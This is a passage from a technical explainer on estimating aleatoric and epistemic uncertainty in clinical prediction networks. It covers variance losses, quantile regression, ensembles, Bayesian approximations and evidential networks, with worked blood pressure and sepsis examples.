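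In theory nothing stops the shrinking. Once the error for one training patient is exactly zero, the loss for that patient is just log σ, which falls without limit as σ approaches zero. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) proves that the unrestricted problem has no finite solution. The usual defense is regularization, a penalty that keeps the learned functions simple, and the paper shows that both the mean and the variance need one. The network memorizes the data if the penalty on the mean is too small, and produces a flat mean and attributes all the variation to noise if it is too large. The switch between these extremes can be abrupt, and repeated runs with the same settings can differ substantially.

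The β-weighted loss does not solve this problem, because it still fits σ to errors on the training data. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), networks that estimated the unknown settings of a simulation remained overconfident with β = 1. The weighted loss closed less than a tenth of the gap to cross-fitting, which learns the noise for each case from the errors of a network trained on other cases.

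A correction that takes less computation is to multiply all the predicted variances by one factor, chosen on held-out data. When Jordahn and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs, this rescaling reduced the β-weighted network's Gaussian loss on test data from 12.1 to 3.32. It made little difference on tabular data, where training stopped before the network had memorized much. Jordahn and colleagues also trained the mean first and then fitted the variance on held-out data, using information from the network's intermediate layers. With only 200 held-out cases, this method beat the rescaled networks for one molecular property.

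Rescaling changes the width of the distribution but not its shape, so a hospital that needs intervals at several levels has to check the coverage of each one. Averaged over 13 prediction tasks, the rescaled β-weighted networks' 95% intervals were close to the intended coverage, at 95.7%. Their 80% intervals were too wide, covering 88.5%, and their 99% intervals were too narrow, covering 98%.

### Quantile regression

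Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of outcomes. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls. A network can predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles directly, and the range between them is a 95% prediction interval that can be asymmetric around the median. If only low blood pressure matters, the 5% quantile alone provides the lower bound.

The network learns a quantile with the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and an outcome y, the loss is

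τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q

For the 90% quantile, predicting 10 mmHg too low gives a loss of 9, and predicting 10 mmHg too high gives a loss of 1. To see why this leads to the right value, suppose that 20 of 100 similar patients have pressures above the prediction. Raising the prediction by 1 mmHg reduces the loss by 0.9 for each of them and adds 0.1 for each of the other 80, so it removes 18 from the total loss and adds 8. When only 10 patients are above the prediction, the amounts removed and added are both 9, and the prediction stops rising.

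If the network learns each quantile separately, the quantiles can cross. The network might predict a 10% quantile of 105 mmHg and a 20% quantile of 103, which is impossible. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (Chang, 2025) reports that when 100 quantiles of school test scores are fitted separately, more than 80% of cases can have at least one crossing. The standard fix is to sort the predictions. Chang objects that this only patches an invalid model, and proposes fitting all the quantiles together with a penalty for crossing. In a simulation, however, the typical error of the quantiles was 3.56 points with this method and 1.12 with sorting. Since sorted quantiles don't cross either, sorting looks like the better default.

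A network can also make crossing impossible by design. The networks in *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) predict the lowest quantile and then a series of steps that can't be negative, each added to the quantile before it. For blood pressure, a lowest quantile of 98 and steps of 20 and 24 would give quantiles of 98, 118 and 142. The paper's networks predict survival time on a logarithmic scale. In six groups of patients, including seriously ill adults in hospital, their coverage was closer to the stated level than that of the competing methods.

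A network trained with quantile regression can still memorize its training data, which can make its intervals too narrow for new patients. Conformal prediction can correct this with held-out data, as a later section explains.

### Outcomes with two peaks

Suppose a patient has just stopped bleeding. There is a 70% chance that the bleeding won't resume and blood pressure will be around 120 mmHg, and a 30% chance that it will resume and the pressure will be around 75, with a standard deviation of 8 in either case. The mean is 106.5 and the overall standard deviation is 22.1. A Gaussian with these values gives a 25% chance of a pressure between 90 and 105, although the real chance is 3%.

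A mixture output can represent both possibilities. The network predicts several Gaussians and a weight for each, and the loss is the negative logarithm of their weighted density:

loss = −log Σ wₖ p(y; μₖ, σₖ)

The weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1. In the example, a correct mixture gives a 95% prediction in two pieces, from 59 to 91 and from 104 to 136 mmHg. Together they are 63 mmHg wide, compared with 87 for the single Gaussian's interval, and the clinician can see that there are two possibilities. A mixture can also represent a skewed outcome, with a second, wider Gaussian to one side of the first.

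In a deep ensemble's mixture, separate peaks indicate disagreement between networks rather than two likely outcomes, because each network was trained to describe the whole distribution. A single network that outputs a mixture is harder to train than one that outputs a single Gaussian, and it can memorize a training patient by shrinking one of its Gaussians onto that patient's outcome.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

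For an event such as sepsis, the predicted probability already expresses the noise. Training a classifier usually minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. If 20 of 100 patients with the same inputs develop sepsis, the average loss is 0.50 for a predicted risk of 20%, 0.64 for 5% and 0.69 for 50%. The loss is lowest at the observed rate, so estimating the noise requires no second output.

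De Jong and colleagues found a common misconception in biosignal research that ordinary networks can't estimate uncertainty at all. They recommend comparing any more elaborate method with an ordinary classifier.

Some classifiers nevertheless learn a noise level for the logit, the logarithm of the odds. Kendall and Gal used this approach to label scenes, and others have since applied it to abnormal heart rhythms. The network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the logit, draws many values from the corresponding Gaussian, converts each to a probability and averages the results. A logit of exactly 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, but if the logit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 77%.

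This lets the network moderate its predictions and so learn less from recordings whose labels tend to be unreliable. But for a yes-or-no event, an ordinary classifier that predicts 77% makes the same forecast as a network whose drawn probabilities average 77%. With only one label per patient, the data can't show whether the spread or the single probability is the right description, so the spread shouldn't be used as a risk interval. Labels from several readers of the same recording would allow a better check.

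### Where clinical noise comes from

A network learns the noise in the recorded outcome, which can be larger than the variation in the patient. Suppose a patient's pressure varies with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg and the cuff adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg. The network learns a σ of 10 mmHg, so its 95% interval extends 19.6 mmHg each way. This interval is correct for the next reading, but an interval for the actual pressure would extend only 15.7 mmHg. Movement, loose leads and clipped signals add more noise, often in bursts. A constant fault is more dangerous because it adds no scatter. If a pressure sensor always reads 10 mmHg too high, the network can learn the wrong pressures with a narrow σ.

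Labels can be noisy too, since experts often disagree about a sleep stage or a heart rhythm. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, for normal and abnormal rhythms alike. If 2% of patients in a group truly have an abnormal rhythm, the recorded rate would be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%. A network that learned this rate perfectly would put these patients above a 10% treatment threshold. A majority vote of several experts reduces the error but hides which cases they disagreed on, so it is better to keep the individual labels.

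Irregular sampling creates noise when the model isn't given the age of each measurement. A lactate value from an hour ago reflects the patient's present state better than one from nine hours ago. If the software carries the last value forward without recording its age, the network has to learn one σ for both. Adding age as an input lets the network predict more noise for older values.

Other noise comes from causes missing from the record, such as pain, a family visit or a drug given after the forecast. *Quantifying the impact of Gaussian noise on aleatoric uncertainty in healthcare data* notes that even clean health records have baseline noise from measurement errors, missing values and differences between patients.

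### How preprocessing creates apparent noise

Developers add to the noise when they simplify the data. De Jong and colleagues write that using fewer features or filtering more aggressively reduces epistemic uncertainty but increases aleatoric uncertainty.

In the earlier example of a missing drug dose, suppose half the patients receive a low dose and have an average pressure of 110 mmHg, and the other half receive a high dose and average 130. Within each group, the standard deviation is 8. A model given the dose needs a σ of 8. A model without it has to predict 120 for everyone, and the 10 mmHg difference between that prediction and each group's mean adds to the noise. The variance rises from 64 to 64 + 100 = 164, and σ rises to 12.8. The model without the dose may be easier to learn from few patients, so its epistemic uncertainty may be smaller, but training it on more patients won't reduce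 its σ to 8.

Heavy smoothing removes interference from an ECG, but it can also remove the small waves that distinguish one rhythm from another. A network trained on too few unsmoothed recordings might confuse the two rhythms, but more recordings would help. After smoothing, the recordings look alike, so the confusion counts as noise, even though a gentler filter would prevent it.

De Jong and colleagues explain that when the noise estimate is high, a second opinion on the same ECG is in theory useless, and a new recording or another test would be better. In practice the estimate comes from an imperfect model, so a clinician may well do better than the model, especially if they can see the unfiltered recording.

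### Detecting a bad noise estimate

The basic check is to divide each error by the predicted σ, square the result, and average over patients who were not used in training or rescaling. The average should be about 1. An average of 4 means that σ is typically about half as large as it should be.

Like average coverage, this average can hide overestimates of σ for some patients and underestimates for others. A network that predicts a σ of 10 for everyone would pass if half the patients had typical errors of 5 and the other half had typical errors of 13. Comparing the predicted σ with the typical error within groups of patients, formed by predicted σ and by diagnosis or ward, can help reveal these mistakes.

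Jordahn and colleagues also tested whether the predicted variance ranks cases by how large their errors are. They removed the cases with the largest predicted variance first and checked whether the average error of the rest fell. If it doesn't fall, the variance doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Most of the networks ranked cases well even when their variances had shrunk almost to zero, so a good ranking doesn't show that the variances are the right size. One method had larger errors on the cases for which it predicted less noise.

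One way to detect an inflated σ is to train a second network on squared error alone and compare the two networks' predicted means on held-out patients. If the second network's means are clearly more accurate, the first network has probably treated learnable variation as noise. Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring the ordinary Gaussian loss and the error of the mean during training, because the value of the β-weighted loss doesn't reflect the model's quality.

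Repeated measurements set a lower limit on a forecast's σ. If two cuff readings taken moments apart show a measurement error of 6 mmHg, no forecast of a single cuff reading should have a σ below 6 mmHg.

Developers can also add noise of a known size. *Quantifying the impact of Gaussian noise* did this with heart disease and diabetes records, and the estimated aleatoric uncertainty rose consistently with the added noise for all four methods tested. A rise alone is weak evidence, because an estimate that is always twice too large would rise too. For blood pressure, developers can also check the size of the rise. If a network predicts a σ of 10 and is retrained after independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added to the recorded outcomes, the new σ should be about 14. A correct rise still doesn't prove that the original 10 was all noise, because an error in the predicted mean would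 have contributed to both values.

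## Estimating what the model does not know

Estimating epistemic uncertainty means considering other relations that fit the training data about as well as the one the network has learned.

### Averaging over all plausible networks

The Bayesian ideal is to keep every possible setting of the network's weights and give each one a probability. A prior distribution gives these probabilities before training. Bayes' rule multiplies each of them by the probability of the training outcomes under that setting, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The result is the posterior distribution. The prediction for a new patient is an average over all the settings, weighted by the posterior:

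p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the patient's record, y the outcome, D the training data and w the weights.

Suppose a model has only three possible settings, which put the risk of death for a certain kind of patient at 10, 30 and 50%, and all three are equally plausible beforehand. If 3 of 10 such patients die, the posterior probabilities are 13, 60 and 27%, and the average risk is 33%. If 30 of 100 die, the 30% setting has a posterior probability above 99.9%. The epistemic uncertainty is almost gone, but nobody can yet tell which patients will die.

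This calculation cannot be done exactly for a large network. If each of a million weights could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have about 301,000 digits. Real weights vary continuously, so the average is an integral over a million dimensions, and no formula solves it. The posterior also has many separate peaks, because very different weights can fit the data equally well while the settings between them fit badly.

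Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample possible weights, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Gillis and Trappenberg describe them as accurate if run long enough, but very computationally demanding. Researchers who used extensive computation to get a reference posterior with these methods found that faster approximations often differ from it substantially.

### Variational Bayesian networks

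A variational network replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q, usually a separate Gaussian for each weight. Training adjusts the mean m and standard deviation s of each Gaussian. At every update, the software draws each weight as m + s × ε, where ε is a random number from a standard Gaussian, makes predictions with the drawn weights, and changes m and s to reduce

loss = −E[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

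E is the average over weights drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. This loss differs from the divergence between q and the true posterior only by a constant. Minimizing the loss therefore brings q as close to the posterior as its simple shape allows, with no need to calculate the posterior.

The software draws several sets of weights and makes one prediction with each. The network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, and Gillis and Trappenberg estimate that training it takes about twice as much computation.

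The typical failure is that q covers only one peak of the posterior. The divergence is large when q gives probability to weights that the posterior makes very unlikely, so q tends to settle on one peak instead of spreading across the gap to another. Suppose half of the posterior probability is on weights that give a patient a 5% risk and half is on weights that give 55%. A variational network that settled on the second peak might give a range of 50 to 60%, which leaves out the 5% risk.

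### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each update, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same patient's record through the network perhaps 50 times, and treat the predictions like those of an ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this is a form of variational inference. The method requires no extra computation during training if the network already uses dropout, but every prediction takes many passes.

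The spread of the predictions depends on the dropout rate. Suppose one unit adds 10 mmHg to a blood pressure forecast. With a rate of 10% and the usual rescaling, it adds nothing in a tenth of the passes and 11.1 mmHg in the rest, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 3.3 mmHg. With a rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 10 mmHg. More training patients would reduce this spread only by changing the network's weights. Developers usually choose the rate to prevent memorization, and the best rate for that purpose may not give the right uncertainty.

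The thinned networks that dropout produces all share one set of weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Gillis and Trappenberg report that dropout usually underestimates epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

Test-time augmentation runs the same network several times on altered versions of the input, such as slightly rotated images. A medical imaging tutorial by CREATIS-MYRIAD classifies the resulting spread in predictions as mainly aleatoric, so it can't replace an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

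### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble, like the one in the earlier blood pressure example, multiplies the storage and the computation for training and prediction by the number of networks. Ensembles commonly use five networks, and Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond that.

Ensembles can reach several peaks of the posterior. By comparing predictions, Fort and colleagues found that separately started networks arrived at distinct solutions, whereas dropout stayed near one. If each of five networks had an even chance of reaching the 5% or the 55% solution, the ensemble would contain both 94% of the time. However, networks are not guaranteed to reach each peak in proportion to its posterior probability. Anchored ensembles come closer to doing so by penalizing each network for moving away from its own random draw from the prior.

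The typical failure, as described earlier, is a mistake that all the networks share. Developers can make such mistakes less likely by varying the training patients or the network design as well as the starting weights.

Ensembles designed to use less compute or memory tend to lose the disagreement they are meant to measure. Snapshot ensembles save one network at several points in a single training run, so the copies usually stay near the same solution. In BatchEnsemble, all members share the same weight matrices, and each member scales them with its own pair of vectors. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each additional member needs 2,000 extra parameters instead of a million. But Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that the members made nearly identical predictions.

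### Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in a network's weights after training. Near the trained weights, the total training loss rises roughly like a parabola. If it rises steeply when a weight changes, other values of that weight fit the data badly. The method treats the posterior over the weights as a Gaussian centered on their trained values, with a variance equal to the inverse of the loss's curvature. For a single weight, a curvature of 25 gives a standard deviation of 0.2. With four times as many similar patients, the curvature is four times as large and the standard deviation falls to 0.1.

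For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so developers often apply the method only to the last layer. This layer's inputs are the patient's features, the network's internal summary of the record. A last layer with 100 features and one output needs a matrix of only 10,000 entries. If z is the feature vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the last-layer weights, the epistemic variance of the output is zᵀΣz.

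This requires no retraining, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that it measurably reduces overconfidence. It still covers only one peak, and it treats the features as certain. If the earlier layers have discarded the information that makes a patient unusual, the last layer cannot recover it.

### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

Feature collapse occurs when a network gives unfamiliar inputs almost the same features as familiar ones. Training only requires the features to separate patients whose outcomes differ. If potassium was close to normal in all the records used to train a sepsis network, the network may have learned to ignore it. A patient with dangerously high potassium would then get the same features as a patient with normal potassium whose other measurements match, and a last-layer Laplace approximation would give both patients the same uncertainty.

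Spectral normalization counters this by limiting how much a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. It works together with residual layers, which add a learned correction g to their input h, so that the output is h + g(h). The software estimates the largest factor by which the correction's weight matrix can stretch any vector, called its spectral norm, and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a limit c. If c is below 1 and the rest of the correction does no further stretching, then for two patients

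‖output₁ − output₂‖ ≥ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ − ‖g(h₁) − g(h₂)‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖h₁ − h₂‖

With c = 0.5, two patients who are 10 units apart before a layer that adds its input back remain at least 5 units apart after it. The guarantee weakens with depth, and after ten such layers the minimum distance is only about 0.01. Actual distances may shrink much less, but developers have to check. In a layer that does not add its input back, the limit prevents excessive stretching but not collapse.

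A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines these layers with an output layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training patients. A Gaussian process treats predictions for two patients as closely related if their features are close, and as almost unrelated if they are far apart. With one noiseless training case and a standard measure of similarity, exp(−d²/2), the variance at distance d is 1 − exp(−d²) times its maximum. That is 0 at the training case, 22% of the maximum at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1 and 98% at 2. If feature collapse gave a different patient the same features as the training case, the variance for that patient would also be 0.

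An exact Gaussian process compares every pair of training patients, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP approximates it with a fixed set of random functions of the features and calculates the uncertainty of the weights on those functions. It takes slightly more computation to train than an ordinary network and makes each prediction in a single pass.

For a yes-or-no event, the output is a logit with mean m and variance v. A common approximation of the average probability uses the shrunken logit m/√(1 + πv/8), which moves the prediction toward 50% as v grows. A patient with a 5% risk at the mean logit and a variance of 9 gets a predicted risk of 20%. The software should report the variance too, because a clinician who saw only the 20% could not tell that the risk was raised because the patient was unlike those in the training data.

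Related methods measure distance differently. Deep deterministic uncertainty, for example, estimates how densely the training patients fill each region of the feature space. It takes low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and uses the entropy of the predicted probabilities to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

None of these single networks can show that the data support two conflicting relations for a familiar kind of patient. Distance can also overstate uncertainty, since a new monitor might change the features a lot without making the prediction less accurate. Gillis and Trappenberg add that these estimates are sensitive to the network's design and training.

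### The entropy split

With several predicted risks for one patient, researchers usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty with entropy. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the probability is 50%. The split is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

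The average entropy is the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which network was right. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the individual predictions to their mean, so it is zero only when all the networks agree.

Patients A and B from the earlier treatment example both have an average risk of 0.30, with an entropy of 0.881 bits. For A, all five networks predict 0.30, so the average entropy is also 0.881 and the epistemic part is zero. For B, the networks disagree:

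| Predicted risk for B | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.286 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 |
| 0.30 | 0.881 |
| 0.55 | 0.993 |
| 0.55 | 0.993 |
| Average | 0.688 |

The epistemic part for B is 0.881 − 0.688 = 0.193 bits, or 22% of the total. Total entropy can't distinguish the two patients, although only B could benefit from a test that showed which risk was right. For the same reason, developers who use total entropy to decide which records experts should label will often choose records that are merely noisy.

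Mutual information also depends on how close the predictions are to 0% or 100%. Two networks that predict 35% and 65% have a mutual information of 0.066 bits, while two that predict 1% and 31%, also 30 points apart, have 0.147 bits. Wimmer and colleagues criticized the measure in 2023 for staying low when networks make different predictions that are each uncertain.

One alternative averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence over all pairs of networks, which gives 0.454 bits for B. This measure responds more strongly to disagreement, but it grows without limit if one network's probability approaches zero while another's doesn't. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version, never exceeds 1 bit. At the bedside, the five predicted risks are easier to interpret than any of these numbers.

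### Evidential networks

An evidential network predicts a distribution of possible risks in one pass. For a yes-or-no event, it outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1. They act like counts of imaginary patients with and without the event, and the average risk is α/(α + β). With α = 3 and β = 7, the average is 30% and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from 7 to 60%. With α = 30 and β = 70, the average is still 30%, but the range narrows to 21 to 39%. When there are more than two outcomes, the network outputs one such number for each, and together they define a Dirichlet distribution.

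Such a network costs no more to train or run than an ordinary one, but each training patient supplies only an outcome, not a correct distribution of risks. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that the usual losses can't make up for this. One common loss averages the ordinary loss over the predicted distribution. Suppose 3 of 10 patients with identical records die:

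| Predicted distribution | 95% range | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3, β = 7 | 7 to 60% | 0.664 |
| α = 30, β = 70 | 21 to 39% | 0.616 |
| All probability on 30% | none | 0.611 |

The loss is lowest when the network expresses complete certainty about the risk, even though ten patients are too few to justify it. This happens because the ordinary loss is convex (it curves upward), so the loss at the average risk is never higher than the average loss. The average loss depends only on the share of patients who died, so the numbers would be the same for 30,000 deaths among 100,000 patients.

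Other evidential networks average the risk first and then apply the ordinary loss. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) shows that many different distributions can then have exactly the same loss. The first two distributions in the table both average 30%, so this loss is the same for both. When the researchers trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 simulated cases, α and β varied widely.

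The same happens with blood pressure. An evidential network for a continuous outcome predicts a mean and three other numbers, ν, α and β. The noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν. With α = 3, the choices ν = 4, β = 200 and ν = 1, β = 125 give identical distributions for the next reading, so no blood pressure reading could show which is right. But the first splits the total variance of 125 into 100 for noise and 25 for epistemic uncertainty, and the second splits it into 62.5 for each.

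Developers usually add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from a flat distribution in which every risk is equally likely. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derived the distribution that such training aims for. For patients with a death rate r, it has

α = 1 + r/λ and β = 1 + (1 − r)/λ

Applying Bayes' rule to n such patients, starting from the same flat distribution, gives α = 1 + rn and β = 1 + (1 − r)n. The evidential network thus uses 1/λ where it should use n. For r = 0.30 and λ = 0.1, the range is 11 to 61% whether there were ten training patients or 100,000. With λ = 0.01, the range is 22 to 40%. In Shen and colleagues' tests on photographs, the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy rose. The aleatoric estimate also changed with λ, although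 the noise in the data was the same.

Setting λ to 1/n would solve the problem for one group of identical patients. But a hospital may have thousands of records like one patient's and only a few like another's, and a single λ can't match both. Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an uncertainty budget for the whole training set. They trained ordinary networks on 100 fresh samples of simulated data and used the spread of their predictions as a reference for evidential networks. The evidential ranges differed substantially from the reference at every penalty strength they tried.

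Parts of Bengs and colleagues' evidence are weaker. Shen and colleagues say that the proofs contain an error about the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point. The simulation is also puzzling. With λ = 1, the entropy of the predicted distribution fell from 9.6 to 3.2 bits as the number of simulated coin tosses rose from 10 to 100,000, so the uncertainty did respond to the amount of data. For λ of 0.1 or more, the results fit a penalty applied once to the whole dataset, whereas the paper's formula applies it to each case. The main conclusion still holds for penalties applied to each case, because Shen and colleagues derive it without those proofs or that simulation.

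Defenders of evidential networks mostly accept the criticism and claim less for the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of search-result clicks, adopts Meinert and colleagues' view that evidential learning is a useful heuristic rather than an exact measurement. Jürgens and colleagues point out that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty, which evidential networks often do well. Shen and colleagues explain this success by comparing the networks to detectors that learn to give large total outputs for familiar inputs. A good ranking can help staff decide which predictions to review, but it doesn't justify attaching a 95% range to a prediction.

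In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller defense. They agree that the uncertainty doesn't vanish with unlimited data, but reinterpret it as uncertainty about the outcome probabilities when the network's weights are fixed. As they corrupted photographs more heavily, their estimate rose along with two other measures of this "distributional" uncertainty, while an ensemble's epistemic estimate followed a different pattern. The agreement is weak support for their interpretation, because all three measures depend on the same total evidence and shrink as it grows. The reinterpretation also doesn't help a hospital determine whether training on more patients would narrow the range.

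Shen and colleagues propose a more practical remedy. They train several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This gives the evidential network examples of the distribution it should predict, which the usual losses do not provide. Training takes at least as much computation as training an ensemble, but each prediction still takes only one pass.

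### What each method captures, costs and misses

The computational requirements in the table are relative to one ordinary network and mostly follow Gillis and Trappenberg. M is the number of networks in an ensemble, and S is the number of random passes for each prediction.

| Method | What its epistemic estimate captures | Training cost | Prediction cost | What it typically misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
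| Variational network | Plausible weights around one solution | About 2 | S | Other solutions that fit equally well |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Sensitivity to switching off units | 1 | S | Other solutions; the spread depends on the dropout rate |
| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between separate solutions | M | M | Mistakes that all the networks share |
| Last-layer Laplace | Uncertainty in the final weights | 1, plus the curvature calculation | About 1 | Wrong or collapsed features |
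| SNGP | Distance from the training patients | Slightly over 1 | About 1 | Conflicting solutions for familiar patients |
| Evidential network | At best, a ranking by unfamiliarity | 1 | 1 | How much data supports the prediction |
| Evidential network trained on an ensemble | An approximation of the ensemble's spread | M, plus one more network | 1 | The ensemble's shared mistakes and any errors in copying it |

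## Testing whether the two estimates can be told apart

Separate estimates of noise in the data and ignorance in the model could help a clinician decide what to do about an uncertain prediction. Van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues (2022) argue for this distinction in overnight sleep recordings in *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging*. As with the ECGs discussed earlier, the clinician would order a new recording if the uncertainty came from noise, and ask an expert to read the existing one if it came from the model's ignorance. Using the estimates to make this choice only makes sense if they respond to different causes.

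### What counts as reducible

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model's inputs, as the example of the missing drug dose showed. It also depends on the type of model, and researchers disagree about how. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to a curved dose response, and its forecasts at high doses are 6 mmHg off however many patients it learns from. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci describe two schools of thought in *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents. One school counts the 6 mmHg error as aleatoric because no straight line can remove it. The other says it isn't aleatoric because a better type of model would remove it. Under the first school's rule, a developer could reclassify epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric by choosing a cruder model.

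Most of the clinical noise described earlier, such as that from pain or an unrecorded drug, depends on such choices, but a few kinds of noise don't. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of radioactive decay, which physical law makes unpredictable for any model.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty on practical grounds, because it shows modelers which uncertainties they might reduce. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), Alamri, Caprio and Brown call uncertainty reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data, more computation or a larger model. A hospital would then report the uncertainty that data from more patients on the same ward could reduce, given the present inputs and network. Alamri and colleagues also warn that a fall in uncertainty is not by itself progress, since a model can become certain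 of a wrong prediction.

The distinction also matters when nobody plans to reduce the uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on each other, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen point out. Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% predicted risk of sepsis. If 20% is the correct rate and the cases are independent, the number who develop sepsis has a standard deviation of 4. If the correct rate is either 10% or 30% for all of them, with equal probability, each patient's predicted risk is still 20% but the standard deviation is 10.7. A manager planning intensive care beds needs to know which situation applies.

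### When more of the same data cannot help

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a case that fits neither category as researchers usually define them. In a clinical version, a hospital has records only of patients who did not take a new drug. Half of them, at random, develop a complication. Among patients who take the drug, either all or none develop the complication, and both possibilities are equally plausible.

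The predicted risk for the first patient on the drug is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knew the drug's effect could predict the outcome perfectly, so the entropy split assigns the whole bit to epistemic uncertainty. One record of a treated patient would reduce it to 0, but a million more records of untreated patients would leave it at 1 bit.

Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data removes, and measure it with mutual information. In this example the definition and the measure contradict each other. Young resolves the conflict with a three-way division, which keeps aleatoric uncertainty as it was and splits epistemic uncertainty in two:

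- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty shrinks only with data from a different source.

A single epistemic number can't tell a hospital whether to collect more records or different ones.

Less extreme versions of this example behave similarly. If the drug causes the complication in either 10% or 90% of patients, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.53 bits and falls to an average of 0.21 bits after one treated patient and 0.12 after two. But if only one patient in 10,000 takes the drug, a training set of 1,000 records has about a 10% chance of including one, so collecting another 1,000 would usually leave the uncertainty unchanged.

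Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some kind of data, but argues that researchers' methods still rely on the literal definition. For example, researchers validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, as Kendall and Gal did with photographs. In the drug example, an estimate that shrank would pass this check even though it was wrong.

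### What ensemble disagreement measures

Young also asks whether disagreement within an ensemble would reveal the uncertainty about the drug. In one experiment, eight small networks learned the version of the problem with rates of 10% and 90%. Since both rates were equally plausible, the best prediction for a treated patient was 50%, and all eight networks learned it. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits.

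This result applies to networks that learn from many possible versions of a problem, so they learn to express uncertainty during training. A clinical ensemble usually learns from a single dataset, which may not determine the answer for unusual patients. Young analyzes this situation for linear models with more weights than training cases. Training leaves some combinations of weights at their random starting values, which makes the models' predictions disagree. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the variance between predictions, although the evidence about the patient is the same. In a simulation with 60 inputs and 20 training cases, the measured variance typically differed from the formula's value by about 2%.

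Real ensembles fall between these two situations, because developers tune the starting weights and often stop training early. Young's proofs remove the usual reason for trusting the size of the disagreement between an ensemble's networks, though the disagreement may still be useful. Testing how well it measures uncertainty in practice requires comparing it with uncertainty that is already known.

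### A ceiling on epistemic uncertainty in classifiers

Mutual information has its own problem as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because a high aleatoric estimate forces it to be low. Wimmer and colleagues raised this in 2023 when they asked which properties a sound measure should have, and *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the main argument. Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty all have the same maximum, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no event. Because the total is the sum of the other two, a patient with an aleatoric estimate of 0.9 bits can have an epistemic estimate of at most 0.1 bits.

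Suppose nothing is known about a patient's risk, so every value from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. The average risk is 50% and the total entropy is 1 bit. The average entropy over all risks is 0.72 bits, which leaves 0.28 bits for the epistemic part. The formula therefore attributes most of the uncertainty to noise, even though there is no evidence about how noisy the outcome is.

The variance split for blood pressure has no such limit. Five networks' estimates of a patient's mean pressure can differ by any amount, however much noise the networks predict.

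### How closely the estimates move together

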